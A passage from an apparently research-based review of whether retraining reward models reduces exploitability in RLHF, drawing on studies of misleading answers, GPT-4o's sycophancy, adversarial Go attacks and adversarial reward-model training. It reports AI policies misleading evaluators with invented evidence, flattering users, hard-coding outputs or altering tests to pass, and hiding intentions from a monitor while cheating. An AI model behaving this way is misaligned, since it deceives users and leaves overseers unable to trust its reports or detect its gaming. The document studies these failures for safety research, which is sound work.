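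Meta measured agreement between annotators with Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 depending on which models were compared, and were near the lower end when the two models were evenly matched, as in the comparison with ChatGPT. This makes retraining harder to judge, because successive versions of one policy also tend to be closely matched.

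The published results compare the finished models with other companies' models, not each round with the last. To check the reward models themselves, Meta separately had three annotators rate individual answers from 1 to 7, and the reward models' scores were well calibrated against these ratings. Meta also compared its reward models with a more general one trained on public data, saw no divergence, and suggested that the repeated updates might be preventing it. The human ratings make that suggestion more credible than a reward curve alone would.

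### What a few hundred answers can rule out

Suppose a developer reads 300 randomly chosen answers and finds no sign of an exploit. If the exploit appears in a share $p$ of all answers, the chance of missing it is $(1-p)^{300}$. That chance falls to 5% when $p$ is 0.99%, so at 95% confidence the data are compatible with any rate up to about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of answers read gives about the same upper limit.

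| Answers read, with no exploit found | Highest rate still compatible with the data | Reading time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 15 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,500 hours |

At a rate of 1%, a service that gives a million answers a day would produce 10,000 bad ones. The current rate is also a poor predictor of the rate after the next round. In the earlier example of an artefact worth one undeserved point, one round of policy training raised its share of answers from 1% to 99.6%. A developer could read 300 answers, find no exploit, train again against the same reward model and end up with a policy that shows the exploit in nearly every answer.

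The calculation also assumes that readers always recognise the exploit. If they catch it in only a share $q$ of the answers that contain it, the limit becomes $1\%/q$. With $q$ at 30%, finding nothing in 300 answers is compatible with a rate of up to about 3.3%. Finding nothing in 3,000 answers lowers that to about 0.33%. If readers never recognise the exploit, $q$ is zero and no amount of reading gives a limit.

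Raters are inconsistent too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and found that identical content received ratings across the entire scale. It argues that people may have no real preference about a routine greeting or a simple fact, and suggests asking them to rate the same item twice to find where their ratings are unstable. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped participants' stated preferences between texts, and the participants did not notice 91% of the swaps.

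Wu's result suggests that many human preferences are weakly held and easy to influence. They still have some value, because participants who overlook a swap may have had a reason for their first choice. Random errors in ratings can hide progress, as with model judges, but the greater danger is that raters consistently prefer the answers with the exploit, in which case collecting more ratings makes the estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

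### Answers that persuade the rater

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF can produce that kind of consistent error, using two tasks with known correct answers. In QuALITY, the policy read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In APPS, it wrote a program to solve a problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

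Wen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had too little human data to train a reward model for programming, so they imitated how people check code. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The training reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the benchmark's two simplest tests and 0 otherwise.

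They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge the answers that the policies before and after RLHF gave to 250 questions per task. Evaluators had three minutes per reading question, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes per program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct judgments and were not told which policy an answer came from.

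RLHF barely changed how often the policy's answers were correct, but evaluators approved more of them. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that evaluators judged correct, measured on questions that both versions of the policy got wrong.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
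| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. Their effort had not dropped, since they used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading task. On programming, they spent slightly longer on the later version (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the set-up, so a few gullible people do not account for the result. When Wen and colleagues trained policies directly on correctness instead, the answers improved and evaluators accepted wrong ones far less often.

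The policies' wrong answers changed after RLHF in ways that explain the result. On the reading task, both versions invented evidence, but before RLHF the evidence was sometimes irrelevant and the argument could switch from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments were consistent and the invented quotations and statistics looked authoritative. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which the wrong programs tended to pass. In one case, the trained policy's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier policy's program.

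A developer who used human approval as evidence of progress would have reported a gain in all three set-ups. Wen and colleagues add that developers' spot checks might also miss the problem, because those checks rely on human judgment too.

### A challenge to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and argued that the set-up was unrealistic. The passages in the reading task averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. In about 86 to 88% of cases, GPT-4o rated the shortened text as insufficient to answer the question. The reward models never received the passage. The policy therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the training with the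 original code, the policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then repaired the set-up that used the general reward model by giving both models the full story, replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and letting the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell while the reward score rose. The missing text therefore explains why the policy learned so little, but it does not fully explain the original decline.

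The criticism is milder for programming. The code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team. They say that popular training software commonly shortens its inputs, and that developers with fewer resources than the largest laboratories may face the same limit. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source. That reason has some merit, since the Anthropic crowdworkers often didn't check a link. But the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice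 and mentioned neither limitation, so its reading results don't reliably show how often ordinary RLHF teaches a policy to mislead.

The human study's results remain informative about human evaluation. The evaluators had the passage and were paid to be right, but they still accepted more wrong answers than before, regardless of how the policies came to argue persuasively for them. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so we don't know how convincing the repaired policy would have been on the 28% of questions it still got wrong. They accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

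### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a problem of this kind with GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It released an update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

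OpenAI published two accounts within days. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the sycophancy to too much weight on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the update had introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations may have made the effect worse in some cases.

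Before the release, scores on OpenAI's fixed evaluation sets were generally favourable. Users also seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend long sessions with each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the favourable results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

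The A/B test was not fully independent of training, because OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it takes from such tests, and the same kind of rating had just become part of the reward. A policy that had learned to earn approval by agreeing with people would be expected to do well on the test. Testing on more users would have measured their approval more precisely, but it would not have shown what they were approving of.

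OpenAI then changed how it decides on releases. It said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and undesirable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It added tests for sycophancy, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional early trial in which users could comment before a release. It also said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes a measurement of how well these changes work.

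### Experts, longer time, tools and targeted prompts

Defenders of human evaluation can fairly reply that most of these failures come from cheap, hurried ratings, and that careful people do better. The reading task supports their point about time. Groups of three to five people produced its correct answers without a time limit, so people could answer these questions. Wen's evaluators had three minutes, but a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read.

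Tools help when raters use them well. The evaluators on the programming task could run the code, but they missed errors because they wrote only a few easy tests. The benchmark's full set of tests would have exposed every program that counted as wrong. Most tasks have no such set, so another language model could point out possible errors instead. However, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers' judgements on a deliberately ambiguous task moved towards a model's suggestions, and it left open whether experts would be less influenced. If the assisting model misses the same errors as the reward model, the rater could miss them too. Wen and colleagues also note that most research on such aids has not tested them on subtle, misleading errors.

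Experts noticed something about GPT-4o that the user test missed, though they couldn't say exactly what. Experts also disagree with each other, at least on qualities that are hard to define. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found a median reliability between experts of 0.53 for ratings of empathy and 0.28 for ratings of fluency, where 1 means complete agreement. A single expert's opinion of a new policy is therefore weak evidence on such qualities, and a developer needs several experts.

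Targeted prompts most reduce the number of answers people have to read. Suppose 2% of prompts come from people describing a risky personal decision, and half of the answers to them are sycophantic. Those sycophantic answers are then 1% of all answers, and a developer would have to read about 300 random ones for a 95% chance of seeing an example. Reading five answers to these prompts would give a 97% chance, and several experts could read those five slowly after every round. But somebody has to suspect the exploit first and write prompts that bring it out. To find exploits that nobody has thought of, people can read the answers of a policy trained specifically to attack the reward model.

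## Why can a win rate rise while exploitability does not fall?

A win rate measures one policy against one opponent, while exploitability depends on the worst policy within the KL budget. Improving the evaluated policy does not limit what the others could do, and a policy trained specifically to attack the reward model may behave nothing like the one the developer evaluated.

### A worked example

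Suppose a policy gives ordinary answers, good answers, and two kinds of exploit, E1 and E2. E1 might be a wrong answer with a confident closing line, and E2 a wrong answer with an invented citation. The first reward model overrates both exploits. The policy has been using E1, so the new comparisons contain many examples of it, and retraining corrects its score. The comparisons contain almost no examples of E2, so its score stays the same.

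| Kind of answer | True reward | First reward model's score | Retrained reward model's score | Share of answers before | Share of answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 35% |
| Good | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40% | 60% |
| E1 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 10% | 0% |
| E2 | −1 | 3 | 3 | 0% | 5% |

All the usual measures improve. The win rate below is against an opponent that gives only ordinary answers. Ties count as half a win, and the judge always recognises the better answer.

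| | First reward model and policy | Retrained reward model and policy |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 65% | 77.5% |
| Accuracy on pairs of different kinds | 69% | 82% |
| Average score | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Average true reward | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Average gap between score and true reward | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The policy's answers really are better, and the retrained reward model overstates their quality by half as much as before. But a policy that always gives E2 would score 3 with a true reward of −1, and that gap of 4 is as large as the worst gap under the first reward model.

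Suppose the reference policy gives 70% ordinary answers, 29.8% good ones, and each exploit once in 1,000 answers. A policy that always gives E2 is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, from the reference. The two policies in the tables are only about 0.4 nats from it, so their results come from a small part of the range of policies that exploitability covers.

Correcting E1 helped a little. Under the first reward model, a policy could use either exploit, and a policy that mixed them equally was only log 500, or about 6.2 nats, away. Retraining therefore added 0.7 nats to the distance a policy had to move to exploit the reward model in every answer. At a smaller budget of 3 nats, the largest possible overstatement fell from about 2.4 to 2.1, a drop of roughly 10%, while the average gap fell by half.

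Even this benefit almost disappears when there are many exploits. If the reference policy had 100 equally common exploits of the same size, correcting one would raise the KL divergence needed to exploit the reward model by only log(100/99), or about 0.01 nats.

### How this arises in practice

The simplest cause is that the policy gets better at the task. In the example, 10 of the 12.5 points in the win rate come from good answers replacing ordinary ones. The first reward model already ranked good answers above ordinary ones, so more training against it could have produced the same gain. The other 2.5 points come from fewer exploits.

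The win rate also does not distinguish between exploits. If the new policy gave E1 instead of E2 in 5% of its answers, its win rate would still be 77.5%. When a new exploit replaces an old one, the win rate can rise simply because the new one is not yet as common as the old one was.

A policy may avoid E2 only because training constrains it. The next table shows the policy that maximises the retrained reward model's score minus the KL penalty, at three penalty strengths.

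| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Answers that are E2 | KL divergence from the reference | Win rate against ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.3% | 0.14 nats | 75.8% |
| 0.5 | 12.2% | 0.87 nats | 77.2% |
| 0.25 | 90.6% | 6.0 nats | 9.2% |

All three rows use the same reward model, with the same exploitability at any given budget. A developer who halved the penalty from 1.0 to 0.5 would see a slightly higher win rate and might think it safe to halve the penalty again. Stopping early can hide the problem in the same way. Restarting the policy from its original checkpoint each round, as in the best-performing setting of Wolf and colleagues, returns it to a point where the exploit is rare and has to become common again.

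Choosing the best checkpoint can also hide exploitability. Mutual-Taught, for example, kept the checkpoint with the highest win rate under its own reward model. If one of ten checkpoints has collapsed into E2 and an independent judge picks the winner, the developer will discard that checkpoint. This benefits users, but the published win rate leaves out the policy that came closest to showing how exploitable the reward model was. Selection also inflates the win rate. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each win rate has independent sampling error on 805 prompts, the one with the highest win rate will look about 2.7 points better than it is.

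When the opponent is weak, an exploit can make the policy's answers worse without lowering its win rate. Suppose an exploit lowers a good answer's true reward from 1 to 0.5, and the opponent's answers always score below 0.5. The damaged answer still wins every time, so the exploit could spread to every good answer without changing the win rate.

When the opponent changes each round, a policy can also keep winning without making overall progress. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* describes three equally large groups of people judging three answers. One group always prefers the second answer to the first, another always prefers the first to the third, and the last always prefers the third to the second. Each group is evenly split on the other pairs. Across the population, the second answer therefore beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third, each 67% of the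 time. A policy could move from the first answer to the second, then to the third, and then back to the first, with a 67% win rate over its predecessor in each round.

The paper's own solution is to look for the policy whose worst win rate against any opponent is as high as possible:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \text{ preferred to } \pi')$$

This is a much stricter test than beating one opponent, but it tests the policy, not the reward model. In the worked example, a policy that always gives good answers would pass, because no other policy could beat it more than half the time. But the retrained reward model would still give E2 a score of 3.

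### Go programs retrained against their attackers

The Go program KataGo performed extremely well in ordinary play but was still easy to exploit. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers first attacked it, and it had learned mainly by playing against itself. KataGo searches ahead before each move, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. With a few thousand visits per move, it plays far better than any human.

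Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze KataGo and trained opponents solely to beat it. The opponents could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see its weights. Training the first opponent took about 20 days of computing on one Nvidia V100 processor, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points.

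Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. The original opponent lost all 1,000 games against this version, which was about as strong as before in ordinary play. They repeated the attack, and the new opponent won all 1,048 games against the defended KataGo without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. The new opponent lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It also beat the undefended KataGo in 97.3% of games at the same level of search, so the weakness existed before the patch, as E2 did before the reward model was retrained.

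Both opponents play Go poorly enough that amateurs can beat them. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone head start. By contrast, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). The versions of KataGo differed, but an ordinary match reveals little about how a program fares against an opponent that knows its weakness.

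In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions that contained the ring attack. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of its 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then extended the opponent's training by about half, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still used a ring, but in a slightly different way.

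In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and also ran their own loop of attack and retraining. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained partly against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the new KataGo. In most rounds, the retrained KataGo won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it had just trained against. It also beat the earlier attackers. Tseng and colleagues then tested the final version against the last attacker from the loop and against a new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions.

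| Version of KataGo | Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before retraining on rings | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Ring attack, trained further | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Ring attack, trained further again | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
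| After nine rounds of retraining | Last attacker from the loop | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of retraining | New attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of retraining | New attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

Retraining made KataGo harder to attack. After nine rounds, the new attacker almost always lost when KataGo searched more, whereas the original attack had beaten the 2022 version at the same level of search. But the last attacker from the loop still won 42% of games when KataGo searched very heavily, after using about a quarter as much computing as KataGo's defence. We can't infer a trend from the win rates of 97%, 47% and 65% against the 2022 and 2023 versions at 4,096 visits, because each is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve and the attackers had different amounts of training.

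For reward models, the most important comparison is between known attackers and new ones. A developer who tested the final KataGo only against the first eight attackers would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, but finding the attacks in their loop took 18 times as much compute as defending against them.

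KataGo's developer offered an explanation in an online discussion of these results, *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*. Rings can differ in size, in the stones inside them and in many other ways. They are rare in self-play, so KataGo gets little practice with them and has many separate flaws. In the developer's view, an attacker finds one or two of these flaws "somewhat arbitrarily", exploits them, and has little reason to look for the others. The worked example has the same structure but only two exploits, while Go has far more.

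Changing the network has not clearly solved the problem. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's, and a ring attack beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined transformer layers with the kind KataGo uses and cut the attack's success rate from 70.4% to 23.9%. But they measured this on 24 existing games supplied by Wang and colleagues and did not train a new attacker against the new network.

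### Where the parallel is weak

In this comparison, KataGo corresponds to the reward model and the attacker to the policy. The attackers only had to beat KataGo, however strange their play. An RLHF policy starts as a capable language model, and a KL penalty usually discourages it from moving far from that starting point. Many strange answers that would fool a reward model may therefore be too far away for the policy to reach under a realistic KL limit. There is no comparable measurement of how far the ring attack is from a starting policy.

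In Go, an attacker can also set a trap over dozens of moves, and KataGo's replies help build it. A reward model usually scores a finished answer once, so an attacker has fewer chances to do this. But KataGo can search for longer when needed, and most reward models can't.

The true reward is also clearer in Go, which makes RLHF harder to defend in this respect. The rules of Go determine who won, so retraining always uses correct results. Reward models learn from the judgments of people or other models, and those judgments may favor the exploit.

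Exploitability can also fall in games. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, a program that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by playing itself. The researchers froze Solly at several points in training and trained new opponents to exploit each version. The opponents earned less against later versions, with their reward dropping to about 0.25 units per round against the more advanced ones. This suggests that Solly became harder to exploit, though this kind of opponent may have been too weak to find the later versions' flaws. Still, training a new opponent against every version measures exploitability directly, so it provided evidence of improvement that an ordinary win rate could not have.

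### Exploits that become harder to see

In the worked example, E2 was no harder to recognise than E1. In practice, it may be harder, because the exploits that remain after retraining are the ones labellers miss.

Suppose labellers prefer an ordinary answer to E1 90% of the time, but the invented citations in E2 fool them, and they choose E2 over an ordinary answer 70% of the time. With enough comparisons, the Bradley-Terry formula gives E1 a score of log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, and E2 a score of log(0.7/0.3), or about +0.8, even though E2's true reward is −1. These scores reward the policy for moving from E1, which people notice, to E2, which they don't, and both human and model judges may rate this as an improvement.

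*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns of this outcome when evaluators and policies learn together. They can reach a "newly obfuscated equilibrium", in which they settle on shared shortcuts that are harder to detect. The paper's clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which a monitor caught a coding model cheating by reading its written reasoning. When the monitor's verdicts were used in training, models could learn to hide their intentions from the monitor and keep cheating.

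That experiment used a monitor rather than a retrained reward model, so it shows that a policy can learn to avoid detection, but not that iterated RLHF usually ends this way. Retraining on careful labels also works against the effect, as long as the labellers can recognise the new exploit. The survey recommends anchoring the loop in external human preference data, because purely self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable evaluator in one of the systems it covers.

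It also recommends treating the two models as opponents. In APO, for instance, the reward model trains to counter the policy's latest answers without new human labels at every step. This could expose weaknesses sooner than waiting for the policy to come across them. But a contest between two models can't by itself establish that an invented citation is false, because establishing that requires information from a person, a document or some other check.

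### When a rising win rate is good evidence

Policy training is itself a search for exploits. E2 scores 3 and a good answer scores 1, so the optimiser will favour E2 if it finds it and the penalty is light enough. If a developer trains for a long time with a light penalty, and an independent judge still finds that the policy is improving, the reward model has withstood a serious search for exploits.

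As a rough guide, in the worked example with a penalty of 0.25, an exploit that appears once in 1,000 reference answers would fill 91% of the trained policy's answers. Suppose instead that training runs until the policy stops changing and E2 appears in no more than 5% of its answers. If training has found the best policy for that penalty, E2 must be rarer than about 1 in 180,000 under the reference policy. A policy that always gives E2 would be at least 12.1 nats from the reference policy, compared with 6.9 if E2 appeared once in 1,000 reference answers. The win rate would then be evidence about the reward model as well as the policy.

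Wang and colleagues similarly argue that self-play in Go tends to find the easy exploits and train the program against them. If a reward model has survived several long rounds of optimisation, its remaining exploits are probably harder for that optimiser to find than the original ones.

To infer from a rising win rate that exploitability has fallen, a developer has to keep the opponent and the prompts fixed, report the penalty strength and how far the policy moved, and include the checkpoints that got worse. The judge has to be independent of the labels that trained the reward model. The simulation by Wolf and colleagues meets the conditions on length and restraint, but its gold model supplied both the training labels and the final scores. Mutual-Taught used an outside judge but selected its checkpoints.

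Even a test that met every condition would cover only the exploits that its optimiser could reach. If a policy writes 500,000 answers during training, an exploit that initially appears once in 1,000 answers would turn up about 500 times at that rate, and training can reinforce it. One that appears once in ten million answers has only about a 5% chance of turning up. A different optimiser, or one that searches deliberately for the reward model's mistakes, might still find it. KataGo had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 processor-days when an opponent trained for 20 processor-days learned to beat it with the passing trick.

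## What happens when a retrained reward model is attacked or optimised afresh?

In the Go experiments, the strongest evidence came from training a new attacker against each retrained program. The equivalent for a reward model is to freeze it after retraining, train a new policy against it, and have an independent judge assess the new policy's answers. Few papers do this, and the four that come closest seem to disagree. In one, an attack stopped working after two rounds of retraining. In another, a new policy exploited the retrained reward model much as an earlier policy had exploited the original.

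### Searching for exploits on purpose

Ordinary policy training finds exploits only as a by-product of seeking high scores. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to look for them. The method, Adv-RM, rewards this policy for answers on which two reward models disagree. The target model must score the answer above its average for ordinary answers to the same prompt, while a second model must score it very low. Such disagreement suggests that the answer is unlike the training data and that the high score is a mistake.

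A simulation with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model tested whether disagreement between two reward models is a sign of a bad answer. Among ordinary answers, disagreement was almost uncorrelated with the gold score (−0.05). Among the attacker's answers, where disagreement was much larger, the correlation was −0.70. Disagreement is therefore a useful sign of a bad answer only when it is strong.

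Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three of the best-performing reward models on RewardBench. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attacker's answer higher than another answer but the judge preferred the other answer. Four annotators judged 50 samples for each method without knowing which method produced them. Two language models also judged the attacks, on 128 prompts.

| Target reward model | Adv-RM, human judges | Adv-RM, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Adv-RM, Llama 405B as judge | Prolonged ordinary training, human judges |
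|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

Llama-Nemotron's measured robustness depended heavily on the judge. It looked far more robust than the other two models when Llama 405B was the judge, but people found it about as easy to exploit as the 340-billion-parameter model. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may fool model judges too. The scoring rule may also have contributed, because a model judge's preference counted only if it stayed the same when the two answers swapped places, so an undecided judge counted as a failed attack.

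For the last column, Bukharin and colleagues trained policies normally, but for three times the number of steps that gave the best performance. In their simulation, these policies often wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. A long training run also searches for exploits, but it missed most of those that the deliberate search found.

Each target had a different weakness. Skywork gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model to answers without punctuation. Attacks did not transfer between the two Nemotron models, so one reward model's known exploits may be of little use for testing another.

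### The same attack after retraining

Bukharin and colleagues next tested whether retraining could remove such weaknesses, using reward models with 8 billion parameters instead of the three leading ones. They added about 1,000 pairs to the original preference data, each marking one of the attacker's answers as worse than an ordinary answer, without human labelling. They then trained a new reward model from scratch, searched it for new weaknesses, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

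This is much better evidence than rescoring old attacks, because the attacker could adapt to the new reward model. However, the test still used the same kind of attacker, and DeepSeek-R1 was the only judge. The attacker also gets no reward for an exploit that both reward models overrate, and Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss such shared errors.

Ordinary policies trained against the retrained reward models stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with a conventional reward model. The scores behind this result came from models (Llama 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and the Llama-Nemotron reward model), with no human evaluation. In the simulation, where the gold reward model measured quality, retraining raised the best score only slightly, and its main benefit was less reward hacking.

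The improvement hardly showed in average accuracy on RewardBench, which rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. Accuracy rose 2.9 points on difficult chat and fell 1.1 on ordinary chat. Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench scores to choose which checkpoints to keep, so even this small gain is not an independent measurement.

Policies performed best with about 1,000 of the attacker's answers added and did worse with more. Bukharin and colleagues attribute the decline to the answers being too similar to one another.

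### A fresh policy after correcting known exploits

Retraining was much less successful in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 35-billion-parameter policy to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient. The reward model had learned from about 30,000 examples based on clinical psychologists' annotations. The paper measured quality with MindEval, a benchmark in which one language model plays a patient and another rates the counsellor from 1 to 6.

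The reward model's score kept rising over 200 steps, but the MindEval rating peaked at 3.69 and then fell, averaging 3.39 over the last quarter of training. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", up from almost none. About half of the fall in the average rating came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which covers natural language and avoiding repeated phrases and formulas. The clinical accuracy rating fell much less, from 3.66 to 3.54.

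The proposed remedy, Dynalize, adds penalties to the reward during policy training. Every five steps, a language model examines a sample of recent replies and their scores for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and writes a penalty for each. A second language model checks every new reply against the list and lowers its reward accordingly. With these penalties, the MindEval rating averaged 3.84 over the last quarter of training.

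The run also produced a list of 20 habits and many replies that showed them. Baldo and colleagues used both to test retraining. They built about 15,000 new pairs of replies. The better reply in each pair had none of the listed habits and scored in the top quarter under the original reward model, while the worse reply had at least one. They added these pairs to the original data and trained a new reward model.

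The retrained reward model's accuracy on the test set was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the original. When a fresh policy was trained against the retrained model, its reward score rose throughout, while its MindEval rating again rose and then fell.

Retraining may have fixed the known exploits, and the policy then found others. Baldo and colleagues favour this explanation, and describe the 15 habits that emerged in the new run as mostly different from the first 20. Some do look new, such as sometimes ending a conversation with a single word like "Night." Many of the original penalties were for padding, so retraining may have pushed the reward model too far towards short replies.

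But the two lists overlap more than "mostly different" suggests. Both include "stacked multi-part questions", repeating the patient's words before asking a question, and explaining the clinical reasons for a suggestion at length. The paper does not report how often the original 20 habits appeared in the new run, so it is unclear how many of them retraining suppressed. The next step would be to search for new exploits if those habits had become rare, but to fix the retraining itself if they had stayed common.

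The better replies all had high scores from the original reward model, so some of them could also have shown a habit that it overrated but that was missing from the list. Retraining would then teach the new reward model to favour that habit too. The filter in Mutual-Taught carried a similar risk.

The experiment covers one retraining in one domain, and outsiders cannot repeat it because the data are private and the reward model is proprietary. Baldo and colleagues also propose Dynalize as an alternative to retraining, which gives them an interest in the result. MindEval is automatic, and one model, GLM 5.2, wrote the penalties, played the patients and rated the conversations. Two other model judges found the same decline in the original run, but that check did not include the retrained reward model. The experiment's strength is that the new policy trained for long enough to show a decline.

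### How much exploitation one retraining removes

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how often policies used particular exploits before and after a defence. They trained a policy called the Hacker to raise its score from a frozen reward model while avoiding detection by the Auditor, a small classifier meant to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal activations.

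In the paper's main method, the Auditor then reduces the reward for suspicious answers during ordinary policy training. The paper compares this method with Adv-RM and with retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Measure | Before RLHF | Original reward model | Adv-RM | Retrained on the Hacker's answers | Original reward model with Auditor |
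|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average answer length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 198 | 184 | 157 |
| Rate of gaming the tests in coding tasks | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Win rate on coding tasks against the policy before RLHF | not applicable | 56.8% | 59.2% | 58.4% | 64.6% |

Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees. Gaming the tests includes writing the expected outputs into a program or altering the tests instead of solving the problem.

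Retraining on the Hacker's answers removed about three quarters of the increase in sycophancy and answer length that RLHF had caused, but less than half of the increase in gaming. It also lowered the policy's helpfulness score on the sycophancy task from 79.2 to 70.4, while the Auditor kept it at 78.6.

Beigi and colleagues call a retrained reward model "a one-time fix that the policy can eventually route around". Their comparison supports only the weaker claim that a good deal of exploitation remained after one retraining. To test whether a policy can route around the retrained model, they would have needed to train a new Hacker against it. The Auditor needs the same test because it also stays frozen during policy training. It may be somewhat robust because it was trained against a policy trained to evade it, but a later attacker might still succeed.

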